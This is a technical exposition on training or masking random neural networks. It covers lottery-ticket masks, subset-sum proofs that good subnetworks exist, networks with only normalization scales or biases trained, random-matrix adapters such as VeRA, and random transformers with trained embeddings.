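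On CIFAR-10, accuracy was worst when $k$, the percentage of weights kept, was close to 0 or 100, and best when it was between 30 and 70. Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. That cannot be the whole explanation, because as many masks keep 30% of the weights as keep 70%, yet 30% worked best on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

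Widening the network also helped. With enough channels per layer and $k = 50$, a masked network with six convolutional layers did as well as the same network with all its weights trained. Part of this comes from having more weights, but a larger pool to choose from is also useful in itself, since accuracy rose with width even when $k$ was lowered to keep the number of kept weights the same.

The ImageNet experiments kept 30% of the weights and compared two distributions for drawing their initial values. One was the Gaussian of He and colleagues. In the other, every weight had a random sign and a magnitude equal to that Gaussian's standard deviation.

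| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy, Gaussian weights | Accuracy, constant size with random sign | Accuracy, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.7% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.2% | 72.3% | not reported |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 68.0% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The best result, 73.3%, equals that of a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights. It is almost five points below that of the same Wide ResNet-50 with trained weights. The masked networks contained no trained numbers, because Ramanujan and colleagues also froze the scales and shifts of batch normalization, which training could otherwise use to switch off whole channels.

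The scale of the weights also matters. Omitting the factor of $\sqrt2$ that He and colleagues derived for ReLU networks sharply lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the weights by a further $\sqrt{1/k}$, where $k$ is the fraction of weights kept, restores the signal lost to deletion. This scaling made no visible difference on CIFAR-10 but helped considerably on ImageNet.

### Choosing among several random values

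A mask gives each connection two options, its random value or zero. In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) instead gave each connection $K$ random values and deleted no connections. Each value has a score, and the forward pass uses the value with the highest score. The scores get straight-through gradients, as in edge-popup.

Choosing between two values per connection gave 97.0% accuracy on MNIST, and choosing among eight gave 98.2%. A larger network, VGG-19, reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10 with eight values, compared with 92.6% after ordinary training. When one of two values had to be zero, which makes the method equivalent to a mask, accuracy in a six-layer convolutional network fell from 83% to 76%. This restriction made little difference when each connection had many values to choose from. The selected values tended to be large, much like the weights that ordinary pruning keeps.

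The next table gives the accuracies in percent on MNIST and for convolutional networks of three depths on CIFAR-10:

| Method | MNIST | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask with sampled connections (Zhou and colleagues) | 98.0 | 66.0 | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| Edge-popup (Ramanujan and colleagues) | not reported | 77.7 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Slot Machines (Aladago and Torresani) | 98.2 | 78.2 | 86.3 | 88.4 |

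The training set-ups differ between rows, so this is not a clean comparison of the algorithms. Ramanujan and colleagues found that better settings alone considerably raised the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' method.

Another way to widen the choice is to change the deleted weights during the search. In *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling*, Gorbett and Whitley (2023) replace the lowest-scoring 20% of weights with copies of the highest-scoring ones every ten epochs (passes through the data). An earlier method, IteRand, gives some of the deleted weights new random values. In their ImageNet tests, a ResNet-50 that kept 30% of its weights reached 67.1% accuracy with edge-popup, 69.1% with IteRand and 69.0% with recycling. Recycling still reached 68.9% when only 20% of the weights remained.

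The initial weights help explain why the two results are similar. In these edge-popup experiments, all weights in a layer started with the same magnitude, so overwriting one could change only its sign. Both methods therefore mostly give rejected connections another chance at a useful sign.

### Proofs that good masks exist

Ramanujan and colleagues gave an informal argument for expecting good masks to exist. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being accurate, the chance that none of $S$ subnetworks is accurate is about $(1-q)^S$. This chance soon becomes negligible as the network gets wider, because $S$ grows very fast with width. However, the formula treats the subnetworks as independent, and they share most of their weights.

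In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first rigorous proof that a mask can select a working subnetwork from a random network. If a random ReLU network is wide enough and twice as deep as a target network, it almost certainly has a mask that makes it approximate the target on all input vectors of length at most 1. The target can be any ReLU network whose weights satisfy certain size limits.

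The construction approximates one target weight $w$ at a time, using an extra random layer between the input $x$ and the unit that should receive $wx$. The mask disconnects an intermediate unit from every input except $x$. With a positive incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$, this unit contributes $ba\,x$ when $x$ is positive and nothing otherwise, so we look for one whose product $ba$ is close to $w$. A second unit with a negative incoming weight does the same for negative $x$. The extra layer is why the depth doubles.

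A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of a given target, so finding a match that close takes on the order of a hundred draws. Ten times the precision takes ten times as many. For a target network of width $d$ and depth $l$ and an error of $\varepsilon$, the proof requires a random network of width about $d^5l^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is far wider than the networks in the experiments.

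Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this by keeping several intermediate units for each target weight. Parallel paths from the same input add up, so the mask can build $w$ as a sum of random numbers. Suppose the target is 0.10 and the available numbers are

$$0.62,\quad -0.35,\quad 0.18,\quad -0.71,\quad 0.44$$

The closest single number to the target of 0.1 is 0.18, which is off by 0.08. Sums can get closer: $0.62 + 0.18 - 0.71$ and $0.44 - 0.35$ both equal 0.09, which is off by only 0.01. The five numbers have 32 subsets, and every target from −0.5 to 0.5 is within 0.045 of at least one subset's sum. Covering that range equally well with single numbers would take at least 12, even if they were evenly spaced.

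Each further number doubles the count of subsets. Twenty numbers have about a million, and near the middle of their range the sums are on average only a few millionths apart. The sums are not independent, so a proof has to rule out large gaps between them. Lueker did this in 1998, and showed that on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ random numbers suffice to approximate every target in a fixed range. Pensia and colleagues adapted his result to products of two random weights and to the ReLU. Reusing the intermediate units across a whole layer then gives a required width of order

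$$d\,\log\frac{dl}{\min(\varepsilon,\delta)}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The theorem covers uniform and Gaussian weights, among others, and a single draw contains good masks for all target networks of the given size at once. The constant in front is unspecified, so the formula gives no width for a particular network.

In *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) independently proved a similar theorem with a width of order $d^2\log(dl)$. They used a special distribution for the weights and conjectured that a uniform one would also work, which Pensia and colleagues' theorem confirms.

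A logarithmic excess is close to the minimum. With $n$ random numbers there are at most $2^n$ subset sums, and each sum covers an interval of length 0.02, made up of the targets within 0.01 of it. Covering everything between −1 and 1 therefore takes at least 100 sums, and so at least seven numbers. Pensia and colleagues apply the same counting argument to matrices and show that a two-layer random network needs a width of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to approximate every $d \times d$ linear function whose largest singular value is at most 1 to within $\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution of the network's weights.

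All of these proofs concern masks that delete individual weights. Deleting whole hidden units cannot beat a trained readout, but Malach and colleagues proved that it can match one if the network has a single, wide enough hidden layer. Deleting individual weights can do more, such as efficiently approximate a single ReLU neuron.

### Masks for attention

Attention multiplies queries by keys, a structure that the earlier proofs do not cover. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended them to it. Imitating the target's query matrix with a single masked random matrix would fail, because each entry could only be zero or the value drawn. However, a head's scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product:

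$$\text{score} \propto x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j$$

Each entry of $W_Q W_K^\top$ is a sum of $n$ products, where $n$ is the head's hidden dimension, so the subset-sum argument applies to the product without an extra layer. The value and output matrices also occur only as a product, and the same method works for them. (A masked query matrix therefore need not resemble the target's, which matters to anyone who inspects single matrices.)

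With $H$ heads and inputs of dimension $d$, each head must have a hidden dimension of order $d\log(Hd^{3/2}/\varepsilon)$, regardless of the length of the input sequence. Another theorem covers whole transformers, but only those without the normalization layers that practical models use.

Otsuka and colleagues tested the theorem on a small synthetic task, estimating how fast a point moves around a circle. They pruned 100 random attention heads to imitate a target head. The error closely followed $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, so adding about twelve dimensions halved it. The error stayed bounded as sequences got longer, but it increased when they stacked more blocks.

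The proof draws the query and key weights from a range $n^{1/4}$ times wider than that of the other weights. This compensates for attention dividing its scores by $\sqrt n$. Otsuka and colleagues tried the same scaling in GPT-2 models of three sizes, using edge-popup to find masks on WikiText-103 text. The scaled models tended to reach a lower loss and came closer to trained models. In all three sizes the best factor was near $n^{1/4}$, or about 2.8. Scaling both the query and key weights by this factor makes the scores eight times larger. A plausible explanation is that without this scaling, random scores are so small that a head spreads its attention almost evenly, and deleting weights cannot concentrate it.

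These GPT-2 experiments support the scaling, but the theorem does not cover them. The theorem requires each head to have more than 768 dimensions, the input dimension of GPT-2 Small, while a factor of 2.8 corresponds to heads of 64 dimensions. At that size, a mask has only one bit for each weight of an ordinary 64-dimensional head, which is too few to copy an arbitrary head precisely.

### Finding the mask

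None of these theorems provides a practical way to find a mask for a new task. The subset-sum construction starts from a target network that has already been trained. Pensia and colleagues applied it to an MNIST classifier with 397,000 trained weights, using a solver to find a suitable subset of random numbers for each weight separately. The whole search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The resulting network used 3.7 million random numbers and kept the classifier's accuracy of 97.19%.

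Searching for a mask without a target is hard in the worst case. Malach and colleagues show that any efficient method guaranteed to find the best mask in a random three-layer network could also learn the best two-layer network for any data, which theorists believe is intractable. The same worst-case result applies to ordinary training, which still works well on many real tasks. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee for edge-popup but doesn't imply that it will fail on any particular dataset.

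A random network can also contain more than one working subnetwork. Gorbett and Whitley ran searches under almost identical conditions and obtained accurate masks that differed greatly.

### Is choosing a mask training under another name?

Edge-popup uses labelled examples, a loss and gradient descent over many passes through the data. Zhou and colleagues argue that "masking is training", because the weights their masks removed had mostly been moving towards zero during ordinary training. To test this, they froze deleted weights at their initial values instead of zero, and the retrained networks usually did worse. They then set deleted weights to zero only if training had moved them towards zero, and froze the rest at their initial values. This matched the original method when they deleted few weights and beat it when they deleted many. Reversing the rule gave the worst results.

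The formula for edge-popup shows the same connection. The ordinary gradient for a weight is $\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v} Z_u$, and the gradient for its score is the same quantity times $w_{uv}$. A weight's score therefore rises exactly when ordinary gradient descent would move the weight further from zero, and falls when it would shrink the weight. Edge-popup uses the same gradient information as ordinary training, but only to choose which weights to keep or delete.

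The number of bits in a mask limits how much it can learn. For the 266,000-weight MNIST network, a mask that keeps half the weights takes up to 266,000 bits. The correct labels of all 55,000 training images take about 183,000 bits, so the mask has room for them. A mask that keeps 30% of the 69 million weights in the Wide ResNet-50 takes 0.88 bits per weight, or 61 million bits. The trained ResNet-34 with the same accuracy has 21.8 million weights, so the mask has 2.8 bits for each of them. That is much less than the usual 32 bits per weight, although trained weights can also tolerate rounding to far fewer.

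The proofs involve the same exchange. Specifying a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes at least 6.6 bits. Picking one of a hundred random candidates takes 6.6 bits, and choosing a subset takes one bit per candidate. In Pensia and colleagues' MNIST experiment, choosing subsets took 9.4 bits per target weight. Specifying a function with a mask still takes information, and the objection that selecting a mask is a form of learning is correct.

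The random values contain no information about the task, and the search can start from any draw. A computer can regenerate the values from a short seed, so it is enough to store the seed and the mask. But the mask works only with the draw it was learned on. In the example of the digit 7, the same mask on a new draw would keep about as many harmful connections as helpful ones. Ramanujan and colleagues note that their masks are specific to the weights.

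The sign of each random weight matters more than its size. In experiments by Zhou et al. and Ramanujan et al., weights with a constant size and random signs worked better than Gaussian weights. All the weights in a layer then have the same size, either positive or negative, and the mask only turns each connection on or off.

The random weights do not have to be independent across the network. In *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave all layers of the same shape the same random weights and trained a different mask for each layer. In a more extreme version, they repeated a single random vector until it filled every weight matrix. They conclude that networks built from so few distinct random numbers can still represent useful functions, because different masks make identical layers compute different things.

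## Training only scales and shifts around random weights

A mask can only keep or delete each random weight. Another method keeps all the weights frozen and trains only a few numbers that control how strongly each unit responds and when it switches on. Many image networks already contain such numbers in their batch normalization (BatchNorm) layers.

### What BatchNorm trains

In a convolutional network, each filter produces a channel, which is its map of responses across the image. BatchNorm computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a channel over the current batch of training images, and replaces each response $x$ with

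$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

A ReLU usually follows. Training adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, so each channel has two trained numbers. By comparison, a 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 channels has 576 weights.

Suppose a frozen filter's normalized responses are roughly Gaussian. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the ReLU lets about half of them through. Lowering $\beta$ to −1 leaves only the strongest 16%. Setting $\gamma$ to −1 makes the filter respond to the opposite pattern. Setting $\gamma$ to 0, with $\beta$ at or below 0, switches the channel off.

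The scales also affect what later layers compute. Each frozen filter in the next layer sums the channels with random weights, and doubling both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for one channel doubles its contribution to every filter in that layer. Training therefore cannot strengthen a channel in some of these filters while weakening it in others.

### Image classifiers with random filters

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and froze all other weights, including the output layer's, at their initial values. They mostly used residual networks (ResNets), in which each block adds its output to a running sum. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers, reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8,300 trained parameters, 0.48% of the total. Training all 1.7 million gave 93.3%. They averaged five runs with different random weights, and the spread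 was often too small to show on their plots. Drawing the filters from other distributions made no visible difference.

Larger networks did better. A ResNet with 14 layers reached 48% accuracy, and one with 866 layers reached 82%. Making the 14-layer network 32 times wider raised its accuracy to 73%. Depth helped more than width for a similar number of trained parameters. A 434-layer network beat the wide network by 7 points, although it had slightly fewer BatchNorm parameters (32,500 against 35,800). The wide network also had about 25 times as many weights in total, so its extra random weights did not make up for having fewer layers.

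ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. ResNet-200 reached 32% top-5 accuracy with only BatchNorm trained. Training the output layer as well raised the best result to 57%, but added about 2 million trained weights. Training the output layer alone gave 2.7% for ResNet-200.

The same contrast appears in VGG networks, which have no residual connections. On CIFAR-10, training only the output layer gave 41% accuracy with 11 layers but 27% with 19. Training only BatchNorm gave 57% with 11 layers and 61% with 19. Extra random layers therefore reduce accuracy when only the output layer is trained, perhaps because they make different inputs look alike, but trained scales and shifts can make those layers useful.

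To check whether any other parameters would do as well, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of $\gamma$ and $\beta$. They report 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at most 4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The 56% is 26 points below their best BatchNorm-only result, but elsewhere they put the gap at 17 to 21 points. Matching BatchNorm on CIFAR-10 took 8 randomly chosen weights per channel in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones. The gap is plausible because changing two of a filter's hundreds of weights barely alters its response, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ scale and shift the whole channel.

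However, small ResNets with all their weights trained were up to 5 to 10 points more accurate than BatchNorm-only networks with the same number of trained parameters. When that number is fixed, learning a few good filters gives higher accuracy than adjusting many random ones.

Training only the scales and shifts switched some channels off. In ResNet-110, 27% of the scales ended up within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% when all parameters were trained. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the figures were 33% and 5%. Setting these scales to exactly zero did not change accuracy, so the channels were expendable. The result resembles a learned mask on whole channels, but training also adjusted the remaining channels. A quarter of ResNet-110's scales were negative, compared with about 5% after ordinary training.

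### Rebuilding a network exactly

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved that scales and shifts can make a large enough random ReLU network compute exactly the same function as a smaller target network. In the simplest case, with one input and one output, suppose the target multiplies its input by 0.3 and the random network has two frozen weights in a row, 0.5 and −0.8. A scale of −0.75 between them gives $0.5 \times (-0.75) \times (-0.8) = 0.3$.

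For a target layer with $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and weight matrix $W^*$, the construction uses two frozen layers. The first, $W_1$, maps the inputs to $d^2$ units, and the second, $W_2$, maps these to $d$ outputs.

1. Make the shifts $\beta_1$ after $W_1$ large enough that every ReLU there stays on for all inputs of length at most 1. These ReLUs then pass their inputs through unchanged.
2. Use the shifts after $W_2$ to subtract $W_2\beta_1$, the constant that the first shifts added, and to add the target's own shifts.
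3. Put the scales between the two layers in a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$, and solve

$$W_2\,\Gamma\,W_1 = W^*$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the equation $\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}\,\gamma_k\,(W_1)_{kj} = W^*_{ij}$. There are $d^2$ such equations, all linear in the $d^2$ unknown scales, so they have a unique solution unless the determinant of their coefficient matrix is zero.

The determinant is a polynomial in the random weights, so if it is nonzero for one choice of weights, it is nonzero for almost every choice. The proof that random transformers keep different prompts apart uses the same argument. In one such choice, each of the $d^2$ units reads a single input and feeds a single output, with a different input-output pair for every unit. Each scale then sets one entry of $W^*$, so the equations are solvable and the determinant is nonzero. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution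 therefore work with probability 1.

The random network is twice as deep as the target and $d$ times as wide in every other layer. For $d=100$, each target layer requires 10,000 units and 2 million frozen weights. It also requires 10,000 scales, as many as the target layer has weights, so the construction does not reduce the number of trained parameters. If the target matrices have rank $r$, a width of $dr$ is enough.

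A deeper network with skip connections can be narrower. Its width can be $dk$ for any whole number $k$ from 1 to $d$, with about $d/k+1$ layers for each target layer. For $d=100$ and $k=1$, that is 101 layers of 100 units. Each layer receives a different block of $k$ inputs, and the proof solves for the scales from the last layer backwards. The number of frozen weights is still of order $d^3$ per target layer. Randomly setting most of the weights in the wide construction to zero reduces this to roughly $d^{2.5}$, and this version works with probability at least $1-1/d$.

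The lower bounds for linear readouts do not apply here, because the scales sit between frozen layers. Giannou and colleagues prove only that suitable scales exist, and gradient descent may not find them. Their theorem also does not explain how Frankle and colleagues' classifiers work. Those networks had far fewer scales per layer than the theorem requires, and they did not keep every ReLU on. Between 28% and 39% of their ReLUs gave zero more than 99% of the time, although many others were always on.

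### Training only biases

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues froze the scales too in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024). In their one-hidden-layer network, $y = A\,\phi(Bx+b)$, the matrices $A$ and $B$ are random, and training adjusts only the biases $b$.

A negative bias can make a ReLU unit output zero for every image. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and no weight is larger than 0.1. The weighted sum is then at most 78.4, so a bias of −79 is enough.

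The proof of their universality theorem uses this to select units. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, some ReLU network with small weights approximates it. A sufficiently wide random network will almost certainly contain units whose weights nearly match those of this smaller network. The proof gives these units the biases they need and silences the rest. The approximation error can be made arbitrarily small, and the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1.

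The required width is enormous, though. If weights are uniform between −1 and 1 and each must match to within 0.01, a unit with two inputs and one output has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. With 784 inputs, the chance is $10^{-1570}$. Williams and colleagues say their proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude, and they treat it only as an existence proof. There is also a limit on how much smaller the true width can be. If we round each bias to one of a fixed set of values, the network becomes a weighted sum of features we can list in advance, so the exponential lower bounds for linear readouts should carry over to it.

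Training only the biases worked well on simple image tasks. Williams and colleagues used the same random weights, in a network with 32,000 hidden units, for seven datasets of handwritten characters or clothing, and trained a separate set of biases for each. Accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size on most of the datasets, and clearly worse only on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Each task used 32,000 trained parameters, compared with about 25 million in the fully trained network, though these tasks are easy for a network this wide.

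With the same 10,000 random units, training only the biases gave 93.4% accuracy on MNIST, and training masks that removed whole units gave 91.9%. The masks kept about 4,500 units. With trained biases, about 6,200 units varied noticeably across images, and silencing the others lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The two methods used overlapping but different sets of units.

For recurrent networks, a second theorem shows that biases can approximate any continuous dynamical system whose states stay within a bounded set, but only for a fixed number of steps. In one experiment, the network had to produce a repeating wave without any input. This worked when the recurrent weights had a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ units, but when they were 10% smaller, the output followed the first peak and then went flat. This is probably because biases can only change the slope at which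 each unit operates, and for common nonlinearities this slope never exceeds 1. Biases can therefore weaken the feedback between units but hardly strengthen it. Training all the weights removed this sensitivity to the initial scale.

With an external input, 1,024 units were enough to predict a chaotic signal, the Lorenz system, 27 steps ahead, and the predictions explained more than 99% of its variance. A fully trained network did equally well, but both soon went wrong when they had to continue from their own predictions. A network with only its biases trained could also control a simulated arm reaching for six targets. It needed about 10,000 training passes through the targets, roughly ten times as many as a fully trained network with the same number of trained parameters.

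### Scaling vectors in fine-tuned language models

Developers often adapt a pretrained model to a new task by adding a small trained correction to its frozen weight matrices. In the popular method LoRA, the correction is a product $BA$ of two thin trained matrices, whose shared inner dimension $r$ is the rank. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, instead draw $A$ and $B$ at random, freeze them, and use the same pair in every layer. Each layer trains only two vectors, $b$ and $d$, which form the diagonals of $\Lambda_b$ and $\Lambda_d$:

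$$h = W_0x + \Lambda_b B \Lambda_d A x$$

Here $W_0$ is the pretrained matrix. Since $b$ starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA with rank 64 trains 524,288 numbers, while VeRA with rank 1,024 trains 5,120. As with a mask, storing the trained vectors and a seed for $A$ and $B$ is enough, and the vectors work only with the random matrices generated from that seed.

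The product $B\Lambda_d A$ has the same form as $W_2\Gamma W_1$ in the theorem of Giannou and colleagues. But adjusting 5,120 numbers cannot produce every possible change to a matrix with 16.8 million entries, so VeRA works only if the limited set of changes it can make includes useful ones.

On six language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, VeRA matched LoRA's average score of 87.8 with the model RoBERTa-large while training 61,000 numbers instead of 800,000. Giving each layer its own random matrices made little difference, but changing the distribution of their entries did. Accuracy at recognizing paraphrases fell from 90.0% to 68.9% when Kopiczko and colleagues drew all entries uniformly between 0 and 0.1 instead of from the Gaussian of He and colleagues. All-positive entries probably make the random directions too similar.

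*GiVA* (Gangwar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) argues that random matrices need a high rank because they contain no information about the task. It computes the gradient of the full weight matrix on one batch of task examples and builds $A$ from the directions in which that gradient is strongest. The next table gives its results for Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on instructions. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions, out of 10.

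| Method | Rank | Trained parameters | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0 | 3.05 |
| LoRA | 64 | 167.8 million | 6.30 |
| VeRA | 1,024 | 1.6 million | 6.17 |
| GiVA | 32 | 1.4 million | 6.11 |

Each score comes from a single training run, so the differences between the three methods may be noise. The lower rank saves time. On a smaller model, Qwen 2, fine-tuning took 27 minutes with VeRA, 12 with GiVA and 11 with LoRA. But GiVA has to store its matrices for each task. In this experiment, $B$ was still random, apart from a step that made its columns perpendicular. In other tests, a random $B$ did about as well as one taken from the gradient, so the benefit came from choosing $A$.

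All these methods rely mostly on the pretrained weights. Kopiczko and colleagues also adapted an image transformer to the CIFAR-100 dataset, using ten training images for each of its 100 categories. Training only a new output layer on the pretrained features gave 77.7% accuracy. VeRA raised this to 84.8%, and training every weight gave 86.5%. Some adapters need no random matrices. *PVeRA* (2025) describes one called (IA)³, which trains vectors that directly scale a pretrained model's keys, values and feed-forward layers.

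Kanavati and Tsuneki (2021), in *Partial Transfusion*, tested the role of pretraining more directly. They trained only the BatchNorm parameters and output layer of four image architectures on nine medical datasets, keeping the other weights fixed at either ImageNet-pretrained or random values. With pretrained weights, this almost always performed nearly as well as training the whole network. With random weights, it mostly performed worse than every other method, including training only the output layer on pretrained features. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the random networks because BatchNorm used stored averages instead of those of the current batch. One architecture with random weights failed to train using stored averages, but learned some of the datasets using batch averages.

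## Random transformers steered by trained embeddings

A random transformer has trained weights only before and after its frozen layers, unlike a network with trained scales and shifts, which sit between the frozen layers. Zhong and Andreas used two-layer transformers of width 1,024 (the residual stream has 1,024 numbers at each position). The trained tables (the token embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding) hold between 90,000 and 627,000 weights, depending on the task, while the frozen attention and MLP layers hold 25.2 million.

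### Four algorithmic tasks

Zhong and Andreas tested the random transformers on four tasks:

- *Modular addition.* The input is two numbers from 0 to 198, and the answer is the remainder when 199 divides their sum. Training used 95% of the 39,601 possible pairs, and testing used the rest.
- *Needle in a haystack.* The input is a list of up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then one of the markers again. The answer is that marker's value.
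- *Decimal addition.* The model adds two ten-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order so that it produces the ones first.
- *Parenthesis balancing.* The model decides whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The next table gives the median test accuracy over ten draws. The last column is for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with all its weights trained.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | LSTM, width 1,024 |
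|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

The random transformers need to be wide. At width 16, full training still reached 97.2% accuracy on modular addition, while training only the embedding tables gave almost zero accuracy. Zhong and Andreas acknowledge that the fully trained model's 92.3% on parentheses probably reflects poor training settings, so that score is not evidence that freezing the other weights helps.

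Parenthesis balancing is also the weakest test of the four. A transformer with its attention replaced by a plain running sum over earlier tokens still scored 97.3% on it, but only 17.7% on the needle task and 26.4% on decimal addition. Those two tasks require a model to pick out particular positions.

Training only some of the tables was not enough for all four tasks:

| Trained parts | Modular addition (unseen pairs) | Needle in a haystack | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
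|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Token and position embeddings | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 100% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100% |

When only the unembedding is trained, the model is a linear readout on random features. It learned 47.9% of the training pairs in modular addition but did no better than chance on new ones. On the needle task and decimal addition, it did about as well as the model with the running sum.

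The size of the frozen weights suggests why. The model normalizes the stream before each attention layer, which gives it a length of about 32 at width 1,024. With weights of standard deviation 0.02, the attention scores of unrelated vectors then have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly. But some pairs of vectors produce a long query and a long key that point the same way. In a head with 64 dimensions, such a pair has a score of about 50, and the head attends to almost nothing else. Trained embeddings can supply these vectors even though the query and key matrices are random. (A less extreme design, described in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), freezes only the query and key matrices.)

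Zhong and Andreas found this kind of selective attention in the needle task. Suppose the input is "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b". In the first layer, a head at each value attends to the marker before it, so the position of the 2 receives information about b. In the second layer, a head at the final b attends to the position of the 2, and the model outputs 2. Induction heads in fully trained models work similarly. The match is easier to arrange here because the final b is a separate token from the earlier one, with its own trained vector.

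In modular addition, the trained number embeddings form a circle when projected onto two of their main directions. A circle suits the task because angles wrap around when added, just as numbers do modulo 199. If each number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/199$, the angles of 150 and 100 add up to one full turn plus the angle of 51, the correct answer. Fully trained transformers also learn circles for this task. Based on two summary measures, Zhong and Andreas compared the random model's solution to the "Clock" algorithm, which adds angles in this way.

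### Memorization and stories

Random transformers do much worse when the task has no simple rule. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random answer from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of integers. Each answer takes 9 bits to specify, so the whole list takes 2.36 million bits. They trained two-layer models of width 128 to memorize it:

| Model | Answers correct | Bits memorized | Trained weights | Bits per trained weight |
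|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 80.5% | 1,900,177 | 659,584 | 2.88 |
| Random | 4.5% | 106,876 | 262,784 | 0.41 |

The random transformer has fewer trained weights, but this explains only part of the gap. If it had stored 2.88 bits per trained weight, it would have memorized about 32% of the answers.

The researchers also trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A random transformer of width 512, with about 10 million trained weights, reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for the fully trained models. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 7% and 26% for the correct next token. A fully trained model of width 32, with 0.7 million weights, did about as well as the random one. The random model's loss was slightly worse with four frozen layers than with two.

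The random model's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but made little sense. In one continuation, a boy's tower falls and he hurts his knee, and the text then breaks down into repeated, contradictory sentences about his feelings. Some of this ability may not depend on the frozen layers, because the residual stream carries each token's vector directly to the unembedding, so the two trained tables can learn which words tend to follow which. Training a model with no layers between its tables would show how much the random layers add.

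### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation for these results subspace selection. Training the embeddings confines the model's activity to a few directions in which the random layers already compute something close to the target.

A linear example shows why this is easier with few directions. Suppose a frozen layer multiplies its input by a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix $W$, and we want it to transform a signal of 10 numbers by a particular 10 × 10 matrix $T$. We need an embedding $E$ and an unembedding $U$ such that

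$$U\,W\,E = T$$

This gives 100 equations, while $E$ and $U$ have 20,480 adjustable entries. A signal of 1,000 numbers gives a million equations and only about two million adjustable entries. In a real transformer, the attention, nonlinearities and later layers add further conditions, and no trained part can correct the signal between layers. A computation that needs few dimensions leaves more freedom to satisfy these conditions.

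A transformer can solve each of the four algorithmic tasks using few dimensions. To check whether parentheses are balanced, for example, it can count each opening parenthesis as 1 and each closing one as −1. The first attention layer attends evenly to all positions so far, which gives the average of these values at each position. A second layer finds the smallest average. The string is balanced if the smallest average and the final one are both zero. Zhong and Andreas describe similar low-dimensional solutions for the other tasks, including one for modular addition that uses at most six dimensions. These solutions use hand-chosen layer weights, so they do not prove that random layers contain the same solutions.

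To measure how concentrated the activity was, they found the ten directions along which it varied most and computed their share of the total variance. If activity were spread evenly, ten directions would account for about 1% at width 1,024, 2% at width 512 and 8% at width 128. The table gives the shares in the embeddings and after the last layer:

| Task (width) | Embeddings, random | Embeddings, fully trained | Last layer, random | Last layer, fully trained |
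|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (1,024) | 72.9% | 42.0% | 44.7% | 13.8% |
| Decimal addition (1,024) | 55.1% | 45.3% | 63.5% | 87.3% |
| Needle in a haystack (1,024) | 31.3% | 35.5% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Parenthesis balancing (1,024) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 80.9% | 98.2% |
| Memorization (128) | 27.5% | 15.0% | 24.7% | 23.4% |
| TinyStories (512) | 43.0% | 29.5% | 31.7% | 17.6% |

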